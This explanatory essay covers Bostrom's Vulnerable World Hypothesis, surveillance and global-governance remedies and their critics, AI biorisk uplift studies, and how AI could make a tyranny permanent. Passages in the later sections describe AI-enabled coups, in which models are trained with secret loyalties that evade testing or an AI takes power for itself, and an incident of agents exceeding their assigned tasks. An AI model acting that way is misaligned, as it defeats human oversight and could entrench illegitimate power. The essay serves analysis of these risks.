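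| 0 | People use a technology because they think its benefits exceed its risks, and they are wrong | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter |

The world can be vulnerable in the "easy nukes" way even if the weapon isn't extremely easy to make. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make one. Most cities will probably survive if the weapon is a small, bulky nuclear bomb. But if it is a disease that can kill billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years, because one group is enough to end it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

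If new technology let a state strike first without facing retaliation, even leaders who are not fanatics could have reason to attack. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack because the other could not find all its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason in any crisis to fire before the other did.

Bostrom doesn't think strangelets are a likely danger, but he gives a real case of miscalculation. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Nine years earlier, before the first nuclear test, scientists had also needed to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

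### Ruling out the milder remedies

Bostrom reaches his two drastic remedies by ruling out the alternatives. His hypothesis applies only if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic condition persists, so the world can escape the danger by halting technological progress or by changing one of the condition's three features.

Halting technological development would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research can make sense. For example, cheaper uranium enrichment would make nuclear power slightly cheaper but nuclear weapons much easier to get. Society can also try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but if destruction remains easier than protection, this only delays the danger.

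Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone to remove most of the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people bent on mass destruction might cut the risk from "easy nukes" vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether causing such destruction with a future technology would take one person or thousands.

An example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, or one in a million of the world's population, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall between one and two, between two and four, and so on up to 8,000. That range contains about 13 doublings. Cutting the 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, so it removes about 8% of the risk. Even a 90% cut would remove only about a quarter.

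Motives matter more when a few states hold the dangerous technology than when millions of people can each add to the damage. A technology that made a first strike safe for the attacker would be much less worrying if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. When millions are involved, even a small incentive is enough to cause the damage. Bostrom guesses that half the world might do something ruinous in aggregate if it saved each of them 1% of their income, or even less. If people became twice as altruistic and held out for 2%, that would help only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

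Restricting materials has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to produce. It fails when the ingredients are widely available, like glass and batteries. Censorship can delay a discovery, but others will eventually make it again. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

### Watching everyone and overruling any state

This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, 80 would still succeed, and only several hundred cities have more than a million inhabitants. If a single attack could kill billions, the police would have to stop every attack.

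Bostrom describes one form such policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government might use the system.

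Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1% only if world GDP exceeds about $110 trillion. When the paper came out in 2019, world GDP was that high only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, it was about $88 trillion, and the system would have cost about 1.2% of it. The cost is probably now under 1% on either measure. He adds that at this price the system might pay for itself by reducing crime, but the $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of what such a system would cost today.

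Domestic surveillance does not restrain the state that runs it. To prevent a safe first strike, some authority must be able to make every nuclear state disarm and then inspect them all. Some dangers would require both domestic surveillance and an international authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says the two remedies together would deal with most vulnerabilities. They would not obviously prevent a miscalculation like the one in his strangelet example, since even perfectly coordinated people would have gone ahead with the experiment.

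This authority could be much narrower than a world government. It would need to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races and control the most dangerous technologies, but could leave almost everything else to states. It would still have to be able to overrule any state on the matters that state cares about most, which the Soviet Union refused to accept in 1946. Bostrom says that, for his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on the world in an emergency would theoretically be enough. So his argument supports having the power to prevent devastation, whether or not whoever holds it is legitimate or just.

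Bostrom doubts there would be time to act after a black ball appears, though many people would prefer to wait until then. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread online in hours. A visible threat also doesn't guarantee agreement. Governments have understood the danger of nuclear war for decades, but they have spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and have not got rid of them. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any ruler who wanted to switch it on, and suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before it could operate.

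Bostrom's paper offers one reason in favour of stronger control, and the weight of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. People often read the paper as a proposal for a global police state, although he doesn't claim that the Panopticon or stronger global governance would be desirable overall. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of either remedy because they are already well known, but he does briefly mention some, such as a world government falling into the hands of a pernicious ideology.

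### Would stronger control raise the risk?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that empowering a global government would probably make catastrophe more likely overall. To suppress dangerous inventions for centuries, the government would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and block any innovation that might make a rival faction rich. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's sketches of such a government include AI that watches everyone and perhaps a nuclear arsenal. Tabarrok points out that states inflicted many of the deadliest events in history on their own people.

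Tabarrok also denies that a government will solve a coordination problem just because it can. National governments could end wasteful farm subsidies, for example, but they keep paying because the people who benefit are well organised and the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. This points to a gap in Bostrom's argument. He says that effective global governance would make a safe first strike trivial to prevent, but by calling it "effective" he assumes that the rulers would use their power well. Farm subsidies may be a poor guide, though, to how rulers would treat a weapon that could kill them too. Whether a flawed world government raises the total risk also depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. If devastation were nearly certain otherwise, even quite a bad government might be safer.

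Tabarrok would rather have faster and more varied invention. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without anyone watching laboratories, and with more inventors at work, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or alongside it. But a disease that ordinary defences could stop would not be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. Defenders would also have to make and deliver a vaccine after discovering it, perhaps to billions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

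Surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this danger after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers so badly in China's Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which harsher control radicalises more people, whose existence then justifies even harsher control. A novel is weak evidence for this, although he also cites scholars who found a nihilistic streak in totalitarian movements. The reasoning about doublings suggests that the effect on the total risk might be modest, since twice as many people bent on destruction would raise it by only about 8%, before counting the attacks that surveillance prevented.

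Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, and is surprised at how little harm has come of it. He proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves people's freedoms and much of their privacy intact. Most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. However, he has no design yet, and the comparison with Apple is limited. Apple can't imprison anyone, and its customers can buy another phone, whereas a worldwide system that people could opt out of would not stop the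 8,000.

### Is mass destruction getting easier?

Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, he writes that he has never seen a data series showing that individuals and small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg likewise found no strong trend in damage by small groups. Hydrogen bombs are far more lethal than rifles, but nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

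Hanson also thinks that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. Some unlikely but terrible scenarios call for more government and others call for less, and he sees no good way to weigh them against each other.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against a gradual slide into danger, but much weaker evidence against a sudden, dangerous discovery. In the "easy nukes" story, the record would have looked just as reassuring until the discovery was made. Tabarrok's own arithmetic supports a similar point. If humanity has made a billion inventions, and every 100,000 of them carried a 0.007% chance of catastrophe, the odds of surviving this long were about even. At three billion inventions a year, which Tabarrok thinks possible in about two centuries, the same risk per invention would leave humanity only a 12% chance of surviving any one year.

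Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that might spread across the planet. (Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry.) He uses the example to answer people who think that if a catastrophe were easy to cause, one would already have happened by accident. Random events produce very few of the possible arrangements of matter, but a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones.

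Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He doesn't think anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies that might ever exist and how these would interact. People can still judge one more plausible than the other, and he thinks the last hundred years of science should make us seriously consider that the Friendly World Hypothesis is wrong.

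Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies and how each depends on others, much like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that society could identify the black balls without guessing and avoid developing them. He answers the objection that this is far too complex by arguing that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that such examples don't prove the map feasible. A good map would also bring back Szilard's problem, because malicious people could use its list of technologies to avoid to decide where to look.

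Artificial intelligence may be the most immediate test of Hanson's doubt. Biological attacks have been rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that powerful AI will give malicious but otherwise average people access to its intelligence, and that sooner or later one of them will use it to kill millions.

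AI models already do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22% on a very hard troubleshooting test in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. AI can also help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices answered about 5% of computer-based biology problems correctly with ordinary internet access and more than 17% with AI.

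AI has not clearly helped novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest randomised trial so far, in which 153 people with little experience attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. AI did help with one task, growing cells, but both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. With so few successes, chance could easily have affected the result. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, is fairly confident that AI had no large effect, but can't estimate the effect precisely.

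Newer models may help more. A later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the AI models in the trial often gave incorrect advice. Developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach manual skill through a screen, so this part of the barrier may not last. Experts disagree about how much has already changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of scientists who warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk so far, according to a September 2026 summary of a *New York Times* analysis on the Greek news site enikos.gr. According to the article, newer models trained directly on genetic data are more concerning.

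An AI that turned every novice into an expert would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense only if small groups of experts could devastate civilisation. Restricting access may still work in biology, because people who want advanced AI or custom-made DNA usually have to get them from a company. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the leading AI developers vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, and the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures like these. They will protect people as long as would-be attackers have to use a supplier that carries out checks.

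## Could a worldwide tyranny last indefinitely?

The surveillance that might stop a lone attacker could also keep a dictator in power. No dictator has yet had anything as thorough as Bostrom's freedom tags, and no totalitarian regime has lasted a century. How past regimes ended suggests what a longer-lived one would need.

Hitler promised a Reich that would last a thousand years, but it fell after twelve, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and then Vietnam invaded and drove them out. Other regimes softened from within. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991, after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had slipped out of its control. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's Communist Party kept power, but Deng Xiaoping soon let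 people return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

A leader's death can therefore end totalitarian rule without ending the regime. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) helps explain why. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that these governments wanted to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers, not just make them obey. People resist that, so the governments relied on terror, and over 100 million civilians died. Caplan thinks only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to stay in power. If so, a ruler who cared more about lasting than about remaking human nature could be much milder. *Stable totalitarianism* is the harsher possibility, in which total rule over a population lasts indefinitely because nothing inside or outside can end it.

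### Successors who lose faith

Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. Each leader must hand power to someone equally committed, and sooner or later one fails to. Khrushchev denounced Stalin, Deng abandoned much of what Mao stood for, and Gorbachev loosened the Soviet system.

Caplan describes the dilemma behind these failures in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a preview of the chapter. A regime that seals itself off completely will fall dangerously behind its rivals. But if it lets its most promising young officials learn from abroad, they will discover that people in freer countries live better, and some of those officials will be running the regime in thirty years.

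A world government would face no such dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its future leaders would have no other society to compare it with. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government" and that the technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

The part about comparison is open to doubt. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, the ruling party bans foreign languages so that citizens won't discover that foreigners are much like themselves. Caplan, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, doubts that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system, and thinks the leaders' paranoia better explains the ban. His argument still holds if it depends on the faith of future leaders rather than that of ordinary citizens. But leaders exposed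 to other societies don't always lose their faith either. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, and then ruled North Korea much as his father had.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admits in a post on Econlib that this involves guesswork, and there is no model behind it. The conditional estimates in the chapter are more informative. Caplan lowers the chance to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during the thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall 5% would imply roughly a one-in-five chance that the world unites. The estimate therefore rests almost entirely on the theory that rivals keep tyranny short, and adds no evidence for that theory.

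Caplan also fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will become the excuse for a world government, which will turn out to be the real catastrophe, though he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His argument is almost a direct reply to Bostrom's case for global policing, although Caplan made it a decade earlier.

### What it takes to last a thousand years

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

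(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Small changes in *p* make an enormous difference over long periods.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The twentieth century gives a very rough idea of where real regimes belong in this table. Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge and the Soviet Union lasted a combined 90 years or so before they fell. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and North Korea's Kim family since 1948, which adds about 155 years without a collapse. Three collapses in 245 years is a rate of 1.2% a year. At that rate, a regime has about one chance in 220,000 of lasting a millennium. For an even chance, the rate would have to fall to 0.07% a year, about an eighteenth as high.

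Foreign armies caused two of the three collapses, and a world government would have none to fear. Excluding those two leaves one collapse in 245 years, or 0.4% a year, which still gives less than a 2% chance of lasting a millennium. By this estimate, a tyranny would be much more likely to last without rivals, but it would also have to deal with succession. The remaining collapse might not have happened without rivals either, since Gorbachev was trying to catch up with the West. Five regimes are far too few to establish a rate, and the regimes that last are not a random sample of possible designs.

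Uncertainty about the rate at which tyrannies collapse makes a very long one more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose a new regime's yearly chance of collapse is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, and a regime with exactly that rate would have a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. But the new regime's chance is 45%, because there is a 50% chance that its yearly risk is only 0.01%. Someone who thinks technology might make tyranny stable should therefore take the danger seriously, even if they expect most tyrannies to fall quickly.

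The formula also assumes a constant rate, but states may become more fragile as they age. The thousand-year threshold is arbitrary too. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, counts an oppressive world regime as an existential catastrophe even if it eventually ends, provided that it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. A regime that lasted only until an outside disaster destroyed everyone would qualify. If humanity instead recovered its prospects after the regime ended, Ord would call the regime a dark age.

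### How technology could make collapse less likely

Better surveillance would help a regime find conspirators before they act. Reliable lie detection could be even more useful, because a ruler could test every candidate for high office and exclude anyone who wasn't a true believer. That would keep Caplan's disillusioned successor out of power. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, points out that some technology works against such regimes. Mobile phones, for example, make it easier to organise resistance, though a government can also use them to track people.

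Life extension would postpone succession. Caplan argues in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, so a country's prospects are bleak until the founding generation has died. A treatment that stopped ageing could keep that generation in office for centuries. A ruler who never aged but still had a 0.1% chance of dying each year, roughly that of a young adult today, would have a 37% chance of living another thousand years. Enemies could make a ruler's risk of death higher than that, and bodyguards could make it lower.

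AI might reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Even Stalin needed soldiers to obey him, officials to keep records and peasants to grow grain. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

Dean Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and then joined OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many human beings. Soldiers and police supply the force, officials run the administration, and taxpayers provide the money. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers and police, automated offices could replace the officials, and the state might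 draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. A government would then have little reason to bargain with its people, who could lose their power even if they still voted.

Ball describes a ruler who needs neither taxpayers nor troops. No such ruler has ever existed, but some oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Their governments can spend freely without taxing their citizens much, and several of them are durable autocracies, but they still need troops who will fire when ordered.

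This independence would probably arrive gradually. Until machines also maintain the robots, supply the power stations and make the chips, the people who do those jobs could in theory bring the regime down by walking out. But a few thousand technicians are much easier to watch, bribe or threaten than an army of a million, so a ruler might be fairly safe from the public long before automation was complete.

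Ball wants a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest, with collective action confined to a few serious risks and kept as narrow as possible. He doesn't conclude that power should be spread as widely as possible, because a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. He wants high-stakes actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while leaving people free to use AI anonymously in many settings. So far these are principles with few mechanisms, and they are in tension with each other, as Ball says. He works for one of the companies whose power would need checking, though the essay gives only his own views.

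### Goals that never change

A dictator who solved every other problem would still eventually die or change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history because advanced AI could set the course of societies for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named this kind of lock-in as a weak point of his argument, called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", and said it drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

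Riedel later helped to write a much fuller case, *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values indefinitely, without losing any of it, and to build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

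The first claim relies on ordinary digital error correction. Suppose a regime stores its founding instructions in three places, and each copy of an item has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. At every check, the regime restores the version that most copies share. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same interval, a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and with eleven it is less than one in two billion. More copies and more frequent checks can push the error rate as low as the regime wants, so long as the failures are independent.

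People can disagree over what an unchanged text means, so exact copying isn't enough on its own. The United States has kept most of the wording of its 1787 constitution, but judges now read it very differently. A human institution can't ask its dead founders what they meant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could also store the AI systems that originally understood its goals, or even detailed emulations of its founders' brains, and restart them whenever a hard question came up.

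AI systems also don't age, and an institution can replace a damaged one with an exact copy. If a system's goals seem to have shifted after long experience, an earlier version can inspect it, and the institution can reset it if necessary. This would remove the main cause of change in past institutions, which was new people with different ideas taking over.

The second claim, about competent pursuit, requires much more. Someone must know how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. The institution must also be able to defend itself, which is why Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it. With no serious rival left on Earth, it would mainly have to survive natural disasters, which it could do by keeping copies of itself in many places.

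Their argument is about what would be feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. It applies to good values as much as bad ones, since the same methods could preserve a guarantee of free elections or a ban on torture. It therefore supports Caplan's fear that a tyranny could become permanent, but it also gives some hope to people who want a world authority with limits that nobody can remove.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

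To establish a permanent tyranny, someone would first have to gain control of the necessary systems. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, might take over a country once AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

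One way a tyranny could arise is through AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. Today, a president who wants to ignore an election result needs thousands of people to go along with it, and many would refuse. If AI systems do those people's jobs and obey whoever is at the top, there may be nobody left to refuse.

Another route is a secret loyalty. Someone with enough access to an AI company could train its models to serve that person while behaving normally in every test. The army and the civil service might then buy the models without knowing about the loyalty. If those models helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it could last long after the person who planted it had left the company.

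A plotter might also succeed by having better AI than everyone else. An AI project could set vast numbers of copies of its AI to work on breaking into military networks or planning a takeover, while the rest of the country had nothing comparable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At that speed, a one-year lead would equal at least a decade of ordinary progress, and courts and legislatures would have very little time to react.

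Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each route:

- Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Military systems should not answer to one person alone.
- Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and companies should protect their models against tampering by their own staff as well as by outsiders.
- AI companies should share their most dangerous capabilities among several institutions that can check each other, keep records of how insiders use them, and tell the public what their systems can do. Governments should buy from more than one supplier.

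MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and the supply of essential chip-making components across democratic countries. All these measures are easier to agree on early, while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. A president or chief executive who already controls the best systems has much less reason to accept limits.

Having military AI refuse unlawful orders may be the most valuable safeguard, because it would restore the check that soldiers used to provide. But it is awkward for a government, which will want its army's AI to follow orders in an emergency. Someone must also define in advance which orders are unlawful, and a plotter will try to make a coup look like the lawful side of a constitutional dispute.

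A participant in the online discussion of the coups report argues that anyone plotting to seize power with AI has to trust it completely, because they can't easily also use people to keep it in check. If the AI secretly has aims of its own, it may take the power for itself. Ball refers to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not foreseen. This risk might deter a sensible dictator, but dictators have often taken reckless gambles. Rule by an AI with goals nobody intended could be just as permanent as rule by a human tyrant.

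### What could still bring it down

Caplan expects conflict between factions inside the ruling party to destabilise most totalitarian regimes long before a natural cataclysm could. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, he writes that Orwell "grossly underrated" such conflict, replying to a reader who suggests that only a cataclysm such as an asteroid strike could end a regime like the one in *1984*. AI officials with no ambitions of their own would form no factions. But if a family or a committee controls the AI, the members may fight over who gives the instructions, and an insider could use the dictator's own methods against the dictator. This would make individual tyrants insecure. Their subjects would gain little if each tyrant replaced the last, although a divided leadership might sometimes have to seek public support.

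Dictators are often badly informed because people are afraid to bring them bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao's regime survived, and North Korea's survived a terrible famine in the 1990s. False information seems much more likely to kill a regime's subjects than to end the regime, at least when no rival can take advantage. A ruler with automated sensors everywhere would also depend less on frightened officials, but would still have to ask the right questions and listen to the answers.

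Drifting goals are a harder problem for the regime than corrupted files. The calculation about copies assumed that errors are independent, but a thousand identical AI systems may all misunderstand a new situation in the same way, and a vote among them would not catch the error. Resetting a system to its original state removes what it has learned along with any drift. The regime can brief a fresh copy on what has happened since, but after ten thousand years the briefing would be very long, and whoever writes it can influence the copy's judgment. Finnveden and colleagues' methods would make change much slower than in any human government. Nobody can test in advance whether they could work for millions of years, and a single successful escape might be enough to end the arrangement.

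Distance could also weaken a worldwide tyranny. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a ruler on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply to any order sent there. No central government could supervise settlements across the galaxy, and Hanson's model suggests how fast competition might reshape colonists who act on their own. But a regime built on preserved goals doesn't need to supervise them, because it can send the same AI with every ship. If the copies stay faithful, the settlements will do what the centre would have ordered. The regime could also forbid anyone to leave, giving up resources to keep everybody within reach. Distance therefore offers people much less protection from a ruler whose agents already share the same goals than from one who needs to give orders.

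80,000 Hours' later profile, *Stable totalitarianism*, argues that a lasting worldwide tyranny is unlikely because a totalitarian regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against rivals, rebels and its own successors. If entrenchment is technically possible and somebody tries it, the profile puts the chance of success at only 5%, partly because the rest of the world would resist. Its rough estimate of the total risk is below 1% over the next century. Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years is similar, at about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. However, 80,000 Hours is estimating the risk of a tyranny that lasts for many millennia, which is a stricter test than Caplan's.

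### Several tyrannies at once

In Orwell's novel, three superstates, rather than one world government, share most of the Earth and fight over the rest, and each keeps its people ignorant of the others. In the podcast interview *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, Caplan says this arrangement inspired much of his argument. Because all three are closed and none can seriously change the others, each can stagnate in safety. A multipolar world therefore gives people living under tyranny an outside comparison only while some powers are free and those people can learn about them.

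Caplan nevertheless thinks a tyranny that crushes all human progress is very unlikely as long as the world has many centres of power, and that a world government would raise the risk from slight to at least medium. North Korea supports only part of this. The regime has lasted since 1948 beside South Korea, which is far richer and freer. Caplan himself says the North's nuclear arsenal might make the regime nearly immortal, and he put the chance that Kim Jong Un will rule until his death at 80%. Independent neighbours have not shortened this tyranny much, but they have confined it to about 26 million people.

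A larger country could entrench itself in the same way. 80,000 Hours suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future, because a dictator who already rules a great power doesn't have to conquer anyone. AI could replace the country's soldiers and watch its citizens, and nuclear weapons could keep other countries out. The country would still have a large say in matters such as who settles space.

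Suppose five equally large tyrannies divide the world, and each has a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any year. If their fates are independent, the chance that all five last a thousand years is only 0.7%, so at least one region would almost certainly become free. A single world tyranny that was equally durable would have a 37% chance of lasting that long. But each of the five regions also has a 37% chance of spending all thousand years under its own regime, so dividing the world would not improve the average person's prospects unless freedom spread between regions. The first country to free itself might spread freedom by broadcasting to its neighbours, taking in their refugees or arming their rebels. The remaining tyrannies would have strong reason to help one another prevent this, by sharing surveillance technology or invading the free country.

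## Would a single world authority stagnate?

A world authority could be elected, honest and humane and still stop improving. Its citizens could criticise it and vote its leaders out, but they would have no other government to compare it with, and they wouldn't miss medicines that had never been invented. Elections and courts, which help keep rulers from becoming dictators, may therefore do little to prevent stagnation.

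The end of Tokugawa rule in Japan shows how outsiders can push a country that has fallen behind to catch up. For more than two centuries the shoguns kept Japan at peace and kept almost all foreigners out. Cities and literacy grew, but the country missed the steam engine and most of what followed from it. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand trade. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and by 1905 Japan had modern industry and a navy that could defeat Russia's. A stagnating world government would have no outsiders to push it, so it would have to recognize on its own that it had fallen behind.

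### What rots and what renews itself

Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* adds decay to the usual list of a world government's drawbacks. He observes that some kinds of systems accumulate improvements while others become rigid and die, and asks which kind a world government would be.

Software usually becomes rigid. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, mostly haphazardly, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. A program with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interact, and one with 200 parts has 19,900. Each change risks breaking something elsewhere, so changes become difficult and rare. Tidying up the structure helps for a while, but the owners of a large system almost always eventually discard it and start again.

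Hanson sees the same pattern in law. Legal codes grow more tangled until someone simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did for Roman law in the sixth century. Firms show a milder form of the pattern. Older firms seem no more likely to die in a given year than younger ones, but they grow more slowly. Industries with many different firms still keep innovating, and life on Earth keeps spreading into new niches even though every organism dies.

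| System | What decays | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | Its body | Offspring and competitors |
| Program | The structure of its code | A new program |
| Firm | Its rate of growth | Younger firms |
| Empire | Its hold on its territory | Neighbours or successor states |
| World government | Perhaps its ability to adapt | Nothing from outside |

The biosphere suggests that a system can stay healthy without rivals. Earth has only one, and it has renewed itself for billions of years because its parts can fail and be replaced one at a time. A world authority might do the same if it let the societies under it succeed or fail separately. Its central institutions would be harder to renew, since there would be no others ready to replace them. Hanson leaves open which comparison fits, and asks whether keeping global governance very simple, with few interdependent parts, would be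 enough to keep it healthy.

He also thinks that countries already behave less independently than their number suggests, because policy-makers increasingly belong to one international community and hesitate to depart far from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance, schools and nuclear power. This matters because independent rulers give a good idea several chances. Columbus found backers in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. If ten rulers each independently reject a good idea 90% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is 65%. If all ten follow the same advisers, the chance falls to 10%.

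### Do monopolies invent less?

Hanson cites economic research on industries to support his comparison. He says innovation in an industry falls greatly once very few firms dominate it. Two of the works he cites examine an "inverted U" pattern, in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition.

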